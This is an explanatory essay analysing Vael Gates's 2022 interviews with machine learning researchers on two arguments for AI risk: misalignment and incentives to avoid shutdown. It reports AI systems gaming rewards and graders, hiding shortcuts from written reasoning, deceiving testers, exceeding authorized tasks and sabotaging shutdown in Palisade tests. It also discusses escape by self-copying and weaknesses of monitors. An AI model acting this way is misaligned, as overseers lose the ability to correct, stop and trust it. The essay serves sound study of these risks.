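# How machine learning researchers responded to two arguments for AI risk in Vael Gates's 2022 interviews

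## The interviews, the two arguments and how many researchers accepted them

The case for worrying about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) often rests on two claims: that a highly intelligent system will not pursue exactly what its designers intended, and that it will have a reason to stop people from switching it off. In February and March 2022, Vael Gates put both claims to AI researchers in a series of 97 interviews. Gates had completed a doctorate in computational cognitive science at Berkeley the year before and, according to Stanford FSI's profile *Vael Gates*, did the interviews during a postdoctoral year at two Stanford centres, CISAC (international security) and HAI (human-centred AI). Maheen Shermohammed later analysed the transcripts quantitatively, and she and Gates published the results in 2023.

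### Who took part

Gates found 92 of the interviewees among people who had submitted papers in 2021 to NeurIPS or ICML, two of the main machine learning conferences, and the other five through recommendations. *Interviews*, the project's own page, describes the 92 as "randomly selected", though this fits the people Gates emailed better than those who replied. Gates estimated from memory that fewer than 5% replied, and thought the low rate had tilted the sample towards friendly, sociable people with time to spare, some of whom wanted the payment. The first email presented the project as a study of how active researchers see AI and the future of the field. It mentioned the benefits and risks of AI in general but left out risks from advanced AI to avoid biasing the sample, as Gates (2022) explained in a Stanford talk that June. This should have kept the topic from determining who replied, but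 it would not have corrected the tilt towards friendly people, who may find it easier to agree with an interviewer's argument.

Eighty-six of the interviews were part of a formal academic study under ethics review. The other eleven, with six conference authors and the five recommended experts, were separate, and Gates posted them in May 2022 as *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*. Gates noted in the comments on that post that the five experts had thought about the subject an unusual amount, while most of the conference authors had not.

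The sample is young and overwhelmingly male. Men made up 90% of it (87 people), and 38 of the 97 were doctoral students, against three full professors. The median age was about 30. Fifty-seven worked in the United States, and roughly three quarters held a university post, a few of them alongside a job in industry. The median h-index was 8, meaning that a typical interviewee had eight papers with at least eight citations each. (That figure leaves out one person with an index above 200 who works mainly outside AI.)

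Each interview took place over Zoom and lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Gates first asked what excited and worried the interviewee about AI, then asked about the world fifty years from now, and then asked whether and when AI might become general enough to do the thinking that all current human jobs require. The project loosely calls such AI "AGI". Gates then presented the two arguments. Gates wanted a dialogue and often argued back, so the researchers were responding to someone with a view on AI risk. In the Stanford talk, Gates spoke of "a very good possibility" that AGI would kill people now alive.

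The timing of the interviews also matters. The usual example of a capable system in these conversations was GPT-3, which generated text and could also do some translation, code and mathematics. The interviews in the academic study ended before several more general models appeared in April and May 2022. Russia invaded Ukraine while those interviews were under way, and Gates suspected that this had made some people more ready to think about catastrophe.

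### The two arguments

Gates introduced both arguments with a "CEO AI", a hypothetical AI that runs a company and is told by its owner to maximize profit while trying not to exploit people, run out of money or cause side effects. Developers train AI systems on an objective (a loss or reward function), a mathematical measure of success. Gates pointed out that researchers find it hard to express human values, preferences and intentions in that form. In *Interview with cvgig* (2022), a conversation with a computational neuroscientist, Gates added that the difficulty might grow as a system learns to act on more of the real world. The CEO AI might then follow its owner's literal instructions but miss what the owner meant.

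Gates then asked what the interviewee thought of the alignment argument, which is that "highly intelligent systems" in general "will fail to optimize exactly what their designers intended them to", and that "this is dangerous". The neuroscientist agreed completely.

The second argument, about instrumental incentives, is that highly intelligent systems will have an incentive to make sure that nobody shuts them off or keeps them from "pursuing their goals", with the same added claim about danger as the first argument. To illustrate it, Gates returned to the example of the CEO AI, whose plans are now failing because people keep shutting it down. If its objective depends on human approval and the humans want a one-page memo, the system can leave out the awkward information, get the approval and continue. Gates stressed that nobody has built a survival instinct into this machine. Staying switched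 on is useful for reaching whatever goal it has, which is what "instrumental" means here.

The first argument needs the second because engineers might otherwise fix a slightly wrong objective by trial and error, as they fix other faults in machines. Gates granted in the talk that trial and error has served people well so far. But if a system with a wrong objective also works to prevent its makers from switching it off or changing it, finding the fault no longer leads to a repair. In that case, Gates argued, "we may only have one shot" at getting the objective right.

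The danger in the second argument also depends on the first, since a system that resisted being shut down but did exactly what people wanted would be far less alarming. A researcher who accepts only one of the arguments can therefore still avoid concluding that AI is dangerous. Someone who accepts only the alignment argument can expect the errors to be fixed later, and someone who accepts only the instrumental-incentives argument can expect the system's goals to be harmless.

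### Counting the answers

In the post announcing the project's website, Gates credited Zi Cheng Huang with labelling the transcripts and Shermohammed with the quantitative analysis. Huang gave people's responses short labels such as "valid" and "invalid", and Shermohammed counted them. By her count, 55 of the 95 people who answered accepted the alignment argument (58%), and 55 of 91 accepted the instrumental-incentives argument (60%).

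Those majorities depend on how the answers were counted. In a long conversation, an interviewee may agree with an argument and later object to it, or object first and then agree, so a single transcript can carry both labels. For the simplified counts, Shermohammed treated anyone who ever called an argument valid as accepting it, whatever else they said.

Fifty-five people count as accepting the alignment argument, and the other 40 who answered never called it valid. Fifty-eight people called it invalid at some point. At most 40 of them never accepted it, so at least 18 gave both answers and are counted among the 55 under the rule. The overlap may be larger, because some of the 40 gave uncertain or unusual replies and may never have called the argument invalid. For the instrumental-incentives argument, 51 people objected and 36 never accepted it, so at least 15 both accepted it and objected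 to it.

If the rule is reversed, so that anyone who ever objected counts as a critic, acceptance drops by a third for the alignment argument and by about a quarter for the other.

| | Alignment argument | Instrumental-incentives argument |
|---|---|---|
| Answered | 95 | 91 |
| Called it valid at some point | 55 (58%) | 55 (60%) |
| Called it invalid at some point | 58 | 51 |
| Did both | at least 18 | at least 15 |
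| Called it valid and never invalid | at most 37 (39%) | at most 40 (44%) |

Neither rule is the correct one. The totals do not separate people who raised an objection and then dropped it, who arguably accepted the argument, from people who agreed at first and then found a flaw, who arguably rejected it. The phrase on the project's page, "pretty split", describes the result better than either percentage. Under either rule, researchers in the full set of interviews accepted the two arguments at about the same rate. This does not support the impression Gates reported in June 2022, from the 86 academic-study interviews, that researchers were much less agreeable about the second argument than about the first.

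Fewer people accepted both arguments, and the larger case for risk depends on both. Of the 68 academics who answered both questions, 44% accepted both arguments, even under the lenient rule. The share in industry was slightly lower, but the difference was well within the margin of error.

The "valid" label also included weak agreement. Gates counted some people as finding the second argument valid when they had said only that it seemed like something that might happen. A single label also doesn't capture partial agreement well. Both arguments end with a claim about danger, which a person can doubt while accepting the rest. When Gates presented the second argument to the audience at Stanford, one person typed that they agreed about the incentive but were unsure about the danger.

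The analysts described their labelling as somewhat haphazard. Huang did most of it, with Gates helping and making occasional corrections. Neither worked blind, and nobody checked the labels systematically. Under the counting rule, one over-generous "valid" is enough to count a person as accepting an argument, whereas a mistaken "invalid" changes nothing for someone who already has a "valid" elsewhere. Readers can redo much of the labelling themselves, since 83 of the interviewees agreed to share anonymized transcripts.

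Two other weaknesses matter less here. Gates skipped questions when time ran short or when Gates judged that an interviewee had no interest, but only two people lack an answer on the first argument and six on the second. If all six had rejected the second argument, acceptance would still have been 57%. Including the five recommended experts also makes little difference. Even if all five accepted both arguments, leaving them out would lower the two rates only to 56% and 58%.

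### Which researchers accepted them

Rejection rates varied a good deal by field. The table groups people by the interests listed on their websites and Google Scholar pages, so one person can appear in several rows. Group sizes are for the second argument and differ slightly for the first.

| Field | Rejected alignment argument | Rejected instrumental-incentives argument | Group size |
|---|---|---|---|
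| Computing | 67% | 33% | 6 |
| Natural language processing (NLP) | 58% | 45% | 11 |
| Computer vision | 57% | 47% | 19 |
| Mathematics or theory | 56% | 44% | 16 |
| Computational neuroscience or biology | 50% | 44% | 9 |
| Applications or data analysis | 42% | 42% | 19 |
| Optimization | 38% | 46% | 13 |
| Robotics | 38% | 50% | 8 |
| Deep learning | 35% | 32% | 25 |
| Reinforcement learning | 30% | 42% | 19 |
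| Near-term safety and related | 18% | 29% | 17 |
| Inference | 12% | 22% | 9 |

More than half of the researchers in vision and in NLP never accepted the alignment argument, compared with fewer than one in four in near-term safety and in inference (broadly, statistical reasoning from data). The near-term safety result is unsurprising, because everyone in that group studies how AI goes wrong. The group includes researchers in privacy, fairness, security and interpretability, and a few people who already worked on the risks of advanced AI. The inference result is based on only nine people, two of whom (22%) never accepted the argument.

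Sorting researchers by how they described their own work in the interview changes some of these figures a lot. Deep learning goes from one of the more accepting fields to one of the less accepting, with 55% rejecting the alignment argument, though only about ten people described their work that way. The contrast between safety and both vision and NLP remains. Gates re-examined the field comparisons for a companion post, *Predicting research interest in AI alignment*, and concluded that they "were chaotic and should not be trusted".

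The same post gives more weight to a link with university rank. Academics at better-ranked universities were more likely to accept both arguments, with a moderate Spearman correlation of -0.37 across 67 people. (Spearman's rho compares two orderings on a scale from -1 to 1; the sign is negative here because the best university has the lowest number.) A correlation this strong would seldom arise by chance (p = 0.002) if it were the only one tested, but it was one of a great many, and neither Shermohammed nor Gates corrected for the number of comparisons. A strict correction for as few as 30 would raise the p-value above the usual threshold of 0.05. Researchers who accepted both arguments also had a higher average h-index, which fits the same pattern. The data don't support the idea that only marginal researchers accepted the arguments, and they only weakly support the idea that leading researchers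 were more convinced.

Interviewees who had already heard of "AI safety" or "AI alignment" were somewhat more likely to accept the arguments, a tendency that Gates called weak but fairly robust. Of all interviewees, 76% had heard of AI safety in some sense and 41% had heard of AI alignment, although Gates warned that people who recognized the second term could not necessarily define it. Of the 55 people who accepted the alignment argument, 30 had never heard of AI alignment. That implies that a little over half of those who had not heard the term accepted the argument, compared with over 60% of those who had. Familiarity also makes it harder to compare fields, because inference researchers, who were the least likely to reject the arguments, were also unusually likely to have heard of alignment before the interview.

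## Would AI systems pursue what their designers intended?

### The case for the argument

Gates reported in the Stanford talk that many of the researchers who accepted the alignment argument did so partly because they recognized the problem from existing systems. Gates's example was an AI playing CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. The developers wanted the AI to learn to win the race, and they used the game's points as its reward. The AI found a small corner of the course where turbo boosts kept reappearing, and it earned the most points by driving the boat in circles to collect them instead of racing.

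The AI maximized the objective its developers had chosen. Their mistake was to assume that a boat with a lot of points must be racing well. That assumption might have been safe enough for a human player, who already knows what a race is for, but it failed once a system was searching for anything that scored points.

Supporters expect the gap between the objective an AI is given and what its designers intended to widen as AI takes on broader tasks. A race has a winner, so the developers could have said what they wanted, but human values are harder to define. Gates pointed out that values differ between people and cultures and have changed since the 1800s.

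The computational neuroscientist in *Interview with cvgig* agreed with the argument and focused mostly on disagreement about goals. Even an AI that is very good at optimizing needs somebody to state its objective clearly first, and the neuroscientist found it "very dubious" that a society, or even a single corporation, could settle on one. The neuroscientist added that companies and governments already abuse people all over the world, and an AI that served their aims more effectively would not solve that.

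The alignment argument Gates had raised concerns systems that don't do what their designers intended, but the neuroscientist also worried about systems that do exactly what their designers want. In the interview, Gates distinguished between aligning an AI with one person and aligning it with many people, and suspected that "even with one person, you still might have trouble". The neuroscientist agreed, reasoning that nobody understands what these systems are doing inside.

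The neuroscientist cited adversarial examples as evidence. These are images with tiny alterations that don't fool people but make an image-recognition network give a radically different answer. The network scored well in training but evidently learned something other than what its developers had in mind. This suggests a second way for a system to miss its designers' intention, even when the objective looks right. The neuroscientist expected far worse from a general AI that deals with people over long periods. The neuroscientist held this view even while thinking that such an AI was at least 50 years away and doubting that current methods would lead to it.

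### Leaving it to ordinary progress

Gates said in the comments on *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* that the wider sample's arguments were generally less carefully thought through than those of the five recommended experts. Other writers have explained several of the same objections more fully.

One objection was that developers would solve alignment in the normal course of building AI. Shermohammed and Gates called the label for this answer "very heterogeneous", so it probably covers people with different ideas about who would solve it and how. Benjamin Todd, in *Why AI won't do what we want by default*, attributes a simple version to Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning. On LeCun's view, getting AI to follow instructions and uphold human values is an engineering challenge like any other, and engineers will eventually meet it. This view makes commercial sense, because an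 assistant that keeps misunderstanding its users loses its maker money until somebody fixes it.

A more ambitious version has AI do the alignment research. The essay *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* imagines running 10,000 emulations of the most competent and trustworthy researchers at ten times human speed. Within months they could do far more alignment research than the field has done so far, and they might think of something that people have missed. This assumes that the emulations are trustworthy, but whether an AI can be trusted with such work is what is in dispute. The essay accepts that people must first align these AI systems, and it argues that this is the easier job because the systems would not be much more intelligent than their makers. *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* rejects both versions. Its first two theses are that safety "will not be solved on its own"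 and that an "AI scientist" will not solve it either.

Gates found the objection confusing. Developers might keep getting better at alignment, Gates said, but this would depend on who was building the systems and what those people wanted, and Gates was not sure that companies had an economic incentive to align their systems perfectly. Gates also said that the number of people working on the safety of advanced AI was growing more slowly than the number working to make AI more capable.

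This reply is only partly successful. It shows that progress might not bring alignment, which is much weaker than showing that it won't. The point about incentives is stronger if one considers which errors a company has reason to correct. Customers complain only about faults they can see, and people who are not customers may have nobody to complain to.

Google has since described a fault of the less visible kind in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026). In one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. This taught the model to keep quiet about shortcuts. It discussed them openly 61% less often, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google also reported that Gemini 4 Argon itself had tried to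 game its grading in rare cases during training, broadly as the boat did.

More than four years after the interviews, Google, one of the best-resourced developers in the world, still could not count on training to produce the behaviour it wanted. But the same document also offers some support for LeCun's side. Attempts to game the grading were rare, and Google learned from the episode as engineers normally do. It found out what the stray penalty had done and cites the episode as a reason not to penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. The episode does count against the idea that the problem goes away without anyone working on it, because the obvious remedy for bad behaviour made that behaviour harder to see.

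### Choosing a better objective

Some interviewees thought the argument assumed that designers would be foolish. They told Gates that reward functions probably won't be designed this way in the long term. The neuroscientist accepted the argument but had some sympathy with this objection. When Gates brought up the CEO AI again to ask about shutdown, the neuroscientist called it "pretty ridiculous" to have such a system maximize profit when it could maximize the happiness of people in the company or in the whole population.

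This criticism of the example is fair, since it is easy to find fault with profit as an objective, and the argument might not work for one that a careful person would choose. The neuroscientist thought it still worked, because even with a kinder objective one could imagine a great many "pathological circumstances". On this view, very simple objectives go wrong when a system applies them to something large and complex.

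A critic can go further and give up on fixed objectives. Gates described how this might work in answer to a question at Stanford. An AI that is uncertain about its goals has an incentive to ask people what they want before it acts. Its designers then don't need to write down human values in advance, but they still have to decide whom the AI should ask, how it should combine conflicting answers, and whether people have had long enough to reflect on them. Gates thought that research on aligning AI with any humans at all was still at "a pretty basic level".

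Asking people also creates a difficulty, because their beliefs about how to reach their goals get mixed up with the goals themselves. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy argue that this is one reason reward functions are "rarely perfect", whether people write them by hand or systems learn them. Suppose a manager wants satisfied customers, believes that customers like short phone calls, and therefore gives short calls high ratings. A system that learns from these ratings may come to optimize for short calls themselves, and hanging up on customers is the quickest way to shorten a call. Marklund and colleagues built a simple example in which even slight confusion between means and goals leads to severe misalignment, with the system doing very well by the reward function and badly by what the person wanted.

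A constructed example doesn't show how often this happens in practice, but it answers the objection more directly than Gates did in the talk. Gates responded to both "we won't design it that way" and "we'll test it" by moving on to the instrumental-incentives argument. That argument implies that a bad objective would do more harm, but it gives no reason to think sensible designers would choose one. Marklund and colleagues do, because the person in their account can be entirely sensible and still reward the wrong thing.

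### Testing before release

The boat's behaviour would have been obvious to anyone who watched it for a minute. Interviewees who raised testing expected that people would similarly try out an advanced AI system, notice what was wrong and add safeguards before releasing it. Nobody expects an aircraft's first design to be faultless, and passengers fly safely because manufacturers look for faults before selling it.

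Gates's reply that people may get only one attempt won't persuade a researcher who rejects the instrumental-incentives argument. *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives a reason for doubt that doesn't depend on the system resisting anything during the tests. It argues that developers have to align an AI before it is powerful enough to kill them, and that the alignment must still hold when conditions change afterward, so they never get to test their methods thoroughly "in the real conditions that matter".

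This is correct, but all tests differ from real use in some way. The difference matters only if it changes the behaviour being tested. When carmakers crash cars on a track to learn what would happen on a road, it mostly doesn't, because the same physics applies in both places. But an AI that had gained a great deal of power would have options it never had in any test, so its good behaviour without them is weaker evidence than the carmakers' results. The argument doesn't establish how much weaker.

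There is now an example involving a system that people could still test and withhold. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, it showed more deception and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorized to do.

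Both sides can cite this case. Well after the problem had become famous, a leading developer built a model that did not behave as intended, so the supporters were right to expect the problem to persist. The critics were right that testing would catch it, at least in this instance, and that a company might act on the result. Some readers will find it more surprising that a company would act, because withholding a model that is nearly ready for sale costs money.

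The case doesn't cover faults that tests miss, but Google's accidental penalty shows how a test could miss one. A tester who read only the model's written reasoning would have seen far fewer shortcuts and might have concluded that the training had worked. Google evidently had another way to detect shortcuts, since it measured the ones the model didn't mention. The testing objection therefore holds up reasonably well for present systems, provided that testers check what a model does instead of relying on its own account. The objection is weakest for systems much more capable than their testers, which are the ones the alignment argument is about.

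### Misaligned humans

Some critics accepted that AI systems would have the wrong goals but asked why this was special when people have alignment problems too. People lie to their employers, pursue their own interests in public office and disagree about nearly everything, and societies have mostly survived it. If AI is no worse, the damage done by human misalignment is a rough upper limit on the risk. One person in the Stanford audience typed a related comment, that "humans have to align their own values".

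Gates gave three reasons for thinking that AI is different, the first of which is power. A person who leads a country can affect millions of others, but few people are ever in that position, and Gates imagined that general AI systems would on the whole be more powerful than humans. This meets the objection if one grants the assumption, because the upper limit exists only as long as the misaligned party is fairly weak. A critic might answer that AI should be compared with companies and states, which the neuroscientist had in mind. These are far more powerful than any individual and often have bad aims. But their record is not reassuring, and they depend on large numbers of people who can refuse to cooperate, while a company run by AI systems might not.

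Gates also noted that people have the opportunity to align AI systems because "we're the ones creating the systems". Nobody can choose a newborn child's values in this way. This is a good reason to work on alignment, but it does little to support the claim that misaligned AI is more dangerous than misaligned people. If anything, it supports the critics' view, since an AI system whose makers can shape its goals might behave better than a person whose goals come from evolution and upbringing.

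The remaining difference is that humans share a biology and have much in common in their cultures and expectations about the world. AI systems could come from anywhere in a much larger range of possible designs, so Gates expected "more alien values" and starker conflicts. Even bitter human enemies usually want to breathe, eat and keep their children alive. This is the best of the three replies because it explains why human misalignment has limits.

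How well this applies to current AI is less clear. Developers train language models on huge amounts of human writing, which may make them more like people than a design picked at random from all possible ones would be. When the model in Google's training run was penalized for mentioning its shortcuts, it stopped mentioning them, as some school pupils would. But a very human fault can still be serious in a system that has much more power than a pupil. The reply to this objection therefore depends mostly on two of Gates's three differences, power and likeness to people, and is only as strong as the forecast that AI will be both powerful and unlike people.

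### Good enough alignment

Some researchers objected to the word "exactly" in the alignment argument, replying that perfect alignment isn't needed. Hardly anything people make does exactly what its designers intended, and most of it is useful anyway. Someone can therefore agree that AI will deviate from its designers' intentions and see no danger if the deviation is small.

Gates listed this objection in the talk and moved on to the next. But the case for risk in that talk depends on a strict standard, under which any gap between an AI's goals and human goals is a source of conflict. Gates argued that if an AI is not perfectly aligned, people who use up resources or try to modify it become obstacles to its goal, and it might step on them without hating them, as people do with ants. In conversation with the neuroscientist, Gates used a looser standard, describing a hopeful future in which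 the AI checks in with people often enough that it is "still doing approximately what you want".

*Six Thoughts on AI Safety* also defends a lower bar. It describes alignment as "robust reasonable compliance" and says it has nothing to do with loving humanity. It also says that humanity can survive even an unaligned superintelligence, but that safety won't solve itself. A person can evidently stop demanding perfection without becoming complacent.

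A designer can't assume that a capable system will behave almost as intended when it optimizes hard for an objective that is slightly wrong. If the harm stayed in proportion to the error, the critics would be right and Gates's strict standard would be unnecessary, but in two examples it did not. Points were a sensible measure of racing in the boat race, yet the system that optimized for them didn't race at all. In Marklund and colleagues' example, a slight mistake in the reward function was enough to ruin the outcome.

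That is an argument against judging a system by how close its objective looks to human values. It has less force against judging a system by its behavior, such as whether it reasonably complies with instructions, because a system that drives in circles clearly fails that test. The critics are right to object to the word "exactly", because an AI can fall short of its designers' full intentions and still be safe to use. But their position still requires systems that reliably do roughly what people ask, and according to the Wall Street Journal, GPT-6.1 Astra had trouble doing even that.

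## Would AI systems resist being shut off, and could people stop them?

### From a goal to a reason to stay on

Gates drew the reasoning behind the instrumental-incentives argument from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell. Bostrom argues that a few intermediate goals, such as self-preservation, acquiring resources and self-improvement, help with nearly any final goal, so almost any intelligent agent is likely to pursue them. He calls this general claim the "instrumental convergence thesis". Russell summarized the case for self-preservation as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", a line Gates quoted at Stanford.

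Suppose a robot's only goal is to deliver coffee, and it chooses what to do by predicting the results. It predicts that the coffee won't arrive if somebody switches it off on the way, so it has a reason to make being switched off less likely. The same reasoning applies if the goal is to cure a disease or sort the post, and it doesn't require the robot to fear death or be conscious. Some interviewees answered that AI will not become conscious, but Gates thought the danger would exist anyway.

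Suppose the robot has a 95% chance of delivering the coffee if people leave it alone, but there is a 20% chance that someone will switch it off first. Its overall chance of success is then 76% (0.8 × 0.95). Disabling the switch would remove the risk of a switch-off, but the time it takes would lower the chance of delivery from 95% to 94%. A robot that only maximizes its chance of delivering the coffee would therefore disable the switch, unless the chance of a switch-off were about 1% or less.

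The conclusion assumes that the robot's objective counts nothing but coffee, that the robot knows people can switch it off, that it can prevent this, and that it acts on the calculation. In the talk, Gates qualified the last assumption, saying only that such incentives might arise if a system is "sufficiently agent-like". Interviewees who called the argument invalid usually rejected one of the first three. Most often they said that developers would not choose an objective with this effect, or that people or other AI systems would oversee the system and stop it.

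### Would training create the incentive?

Some interviewees objected to the idea that an AI system would resist being shut off, telling Gates that reward functions "don't work this way". A system learns to do whatever scores well on its objective, so if nothing in that objective rewards staying switched on, it is hard to see why the system would tend to stay on.

One reply to this is the coffee robot, which has a reason to disable its off switch even though its objective doesn't mention survival. An essay from The Roots of Progress argues against worrying too much about power-seeking AI and sums up the opposing thesis as "There are no safe goals".

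That is too strong, because the robot's designers could subtract points for touching the switch, and a large enough penalty would change the result. The robot might then ask a colleague to guard the switch, which the penalty doesn't cover, so the designers would again face the problem of writing down everything they want. They could instead choose a different kind of goal. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein, 2024) proposes an AI whose goal is its own shutdown. If it could reach its off button, it would press it. If it worked out how to escape human control, it would shut down instead of harming anyone, so the goal also serves as a tripwire for dangerous abilities.

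The main challenge to this proposal is that such an AI would have an incentive to manipulate people into shutting it down. Goldstein thinks the problem is not so serious, but it seems hard to avoid altogether. An AI that presses the button at once does no work, so its makers would have to keep the button out of reach for a while to get anything useful from it. During that time, the AI would have a reason to manipulate them. The proposal still shows that an AI need not have an incentive to stay on.

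Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, makes a better argument for the critics' side than most critics made to Gates. She distinguishes a utility maximizer, which always does whatever best serves its goal given its beliefs, from a "pseudo-agent", which pushes towards a goal without taking every opportunity to reach it. All real agents are pseudo-agents to some degree, because perfect maximization would take too much computation. Her examples range from a thermostat to a system that builds a mining empire to keep a room at 68 degrees.

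Grace imagines a household robot made from a huge number of fixed responses, such as "if body is in hallway, move North". It could tidy a house reliably without looking for new ways to keep the house tidy. The robot can't tidy when it is switched off, so in a sense it has the incentive to avoid shutdown that Gates described. But it would not act on that incentive unless one of its responses happened to involve the switch. This is a gap in the argument, because a system will not necessarily do what would help it reach its goal.

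Grace also thinks buyers may prefer systems that stay in this gap. Employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways. If strong maximizers are as destructive as the argument implies, customers have a reason to buy something milder. She grants that buyers also have a reason to want more agency, because a system that plans for itself saves its owner the trouble of planning. She also grants that the market will probably favour more agency than is good for society, since some of the harm falls on people other than the buyer.

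One of her more reassuring scenarios now looks dated. In it, demand stays mostly with systems like GPT or DALL-E (an image generator), which turn an input into an output without pursuing a goal. Companies have since used AI agents for long tasks that require planning. Her broader point still holds, because an agent can spend a day fixing software without treating everything else in the world as a means to that end. But shutdown is more relevant to these agents, because stopping one halfway through a long task would keep it from finishing.

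### What tests have found since 2022

Gates said in 2022 that no current system showed these incentives, and thought this was because the systems reasoned too poorly and worked in settings that were too simple. Since then, the research group Palisade has run tests in which some models sabotaged attempts to shut them down. OpenAI's o3 did so frequently.

People disagree about whether the models that resisted shutdown had acquired a general tendency to preserve themselves or were only trying to finish their assigned tasks. *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* takes the latter view, attributing the resistance of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in an experiment to ambiguous instructions. The model had been told to solve maths problems and also to allow a shutdown, which would have left problems unsolved.

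This is good evidence against a survival instinct, but Gates's argument didn't include one. A model that blocks a shutdown to finish its maths problems behaves much like the coffee robot. The explanation is more useful to critics as a reason for optimism, since writing clearer instructions is easier than removing a general drive. But o3 sometimes sabotaged the shutdown even after being warned to comply, so making instructions clear enough may be harder than it sounds.

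### Could people keep control?

Other critics worried less about what an AI would try to do, because they expected people to be able to stop it. The simplest method they suggested was to stop it physically. Gates often objected that an AI as good at reasoning as a person may know that people intend to stop it and may put barriers in their way. For example, it could upload itself to the internet, which would make it much harder to stop.

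An AI that knows someone plans to shut it off may still be unable to prevent it, just as prisoners who know what the guards intend mostly stay in prison. To escape in the way Gates described, an AI would need a connection to the outside, a way to copy itself unnoticed, and computers elsewhere to run on. Its developers can try to deny it all three.

Developers can, for example, train a model without live internet access. If the model got online anyway and they paused its training, that would support the critics, since people would have stopped it. But it would also support Gates, because the model would have gained the outside connection that an escaping system would need first.

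An off switch also helps only if somebody notices a reason to use it. Many interviewees therefore relied on people to check the AI's decisions, or on one AI system to monitor another. Gates said they would be "very excited" to have good human oversight, but thought that putting a person in charge of watching would not be enough, because the AI might think better than the person and deceive them. The CEO example is a small case of this, since the human reads and approves the one-page memo without actually overseeing anything.

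An AI monitor could handle more material than a human one, since it can read every memo and doesn't get bored. Gates offered no separate reply to this version in the talk. But people would need to trust the monitor too. A monitor as capable as the system it watches may have the same alignment problem, while a weaker one may miss what a person would miss. A second system is still worth having, because a problem would get through only if both failed. It adds less protection if the two are likely to fail together, as they might if their developers trained them in the same way.

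Gates more easily answered the suggestion that people should just not tell the AI that they can shut it off. Gates replied that a system operating in the real world will find out that machines get shut down as it tries to navigate that world. This seems right, because language models learn from what people have written, and that text probably already reveals that people can shut AI systems off. An AI that knew too little about machines to have heard of an off switch would also be bad at running a company.

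### When switching AI off costs too much

Some interviewees expected that if AI was becoming dangerous, people would notice and stop. Gates doubted that humans are good at stopping something with so much money and power behind it. David Duvenaud, a statistics professor who works on deep learning, set out a fuller version of this worry in Gates's *Interview with David Duvenaud* (2022).

Duvenaud argued that civilization currently needs people to run it, and that people who stop being useful will sooner or later lose their power. Employers have a huge incentive to replace humans with AI because humans are "so unruly, and messy, and unreliable". Eventually, AI systems that nobody can vouch for would make most of a society's decisions, in ways nobody can follow. People might well realize this was dangerous, but by then, Duvenaud thought, turning everything off would be too "devastating economically",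 and those with a stake in the new arrangement would marginalize anyone who called for a return to human control.

He compared humanity's position to that of monkeys today. Primates produced something slightly smarter than themselves and slightly unaligned with them, he said, and now no monkey can give a speech to change what humans do with the jungle.

Duvenaud's worry would remain even if every off switch worked perfectly and every AI system were indifferent to being shut off. Researchers who reject the instrumental-incentives argument because they think people will stay in control therefore still have to answer it.

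People would rarely need to turn off all AI at once, and an economy can survive the loss of one faulty system if others can take over its work. Governments also closed large parts of their economies in 2020, at enormous cost, so expense alone does not make a shutdown impossible. But those closures were temporary, and governments still had the authority to order them. Duvenaud expected that authority to weaken as well.

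He later co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which develops the idea at length, arguing that people could lose their influence over the main systems of society through ordinary incentives, even without hostile AI or a single great advance in AI capabilities. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes such scenarios and points out that they all assume AI progress continues uninterrupted while humans lose power. That assumption may be wrong, because AI development depends on working power grids, courts and supply chains. If the loss of human influence damaged those, it might slow the AI progress that was causing it. This would be a poor safety mechanism, though, since it would take effect only after considerable damage.

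Duvenaud was an atypical interviewee. He called himself a "hanger-on" to the AI safety world and estimated that he had spent 400 or 500 hours on AI safety research. But he probably took part as a conference author and not as one of the five recommended experts, since his interview took place on 2 February 2022, the day Gates's academic study began. Gates does not put either argument to him in the published transcript, so his pessimism about control can't be counted as agreement with the instrumental-incentives argument.

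### Were researchers less convinced by this argument?

Gates told the Stanford audience that researchers had been "much less agreeable" about instrumental incentives than about the earlier questions, partly because of how much danger the argument implies. In a later count, Shermohammed found that acceptance of the two arguments was almost equal, with instrumental incentives very slightly ahead.

Missing answers don't explain the difference. If everyone without an answer to an argument had rejected it, each argument would have 55 acceptances out of 97.

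The talk also covered only the 86 academic interviews, while the final count includes the other eleven. If all eleven of those interviewees had accepted the instrumental-incentives argument and rejected the alignment argument, acceptance among the 86 would have been 55% for instrumental incentives and 65% for alignment. Even in this very unlikely case, the gap would be only ten points, which is weak support for "much less".

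The counting rule is a more promising explanation, because it counts a single "yes" the same whether a researcher gives it immediately or after a long debate. Gates spent a lot of time debating instrumental incentives, and some of the agreement was lukewarm. If researchers resisted that argument for longer and then agreed without much conviction, Gates would have remembered the resistance, but the count would include only the agreement. The rule doesn't automatically favour either argument, though, because it treats both alike, and a slightly smaller share of people objected at some point to instrumental incentives (56%) than to alignment (61%).

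Gates may also have misjudged, since the analysis was unfinished in June 2022. Someone could test both possibilities by rereading the transcripts and rating how firmly each person agreed.

### Tools and agents

The same disagreements appear in a later survey based partly on these interviews, Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). Field used a language model to extract the main objections from 42 of Gates's interviews and rewrote the top nine as statements. He then asked 111 AI experts how much they agreed with each. About two thirds of the experts were academics, and roughly ten were AI safety researchers. Only about 10% of the people he emailed replied.

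Field found that the answers fell into two clusters. People who saw AI as a "controllable tool" tended to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn them off, and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. People who saw AI as an "uncontrollable agent" expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. The table lists the three statements closest to Gates's second argument, with average ratings on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

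| Statement | All who agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
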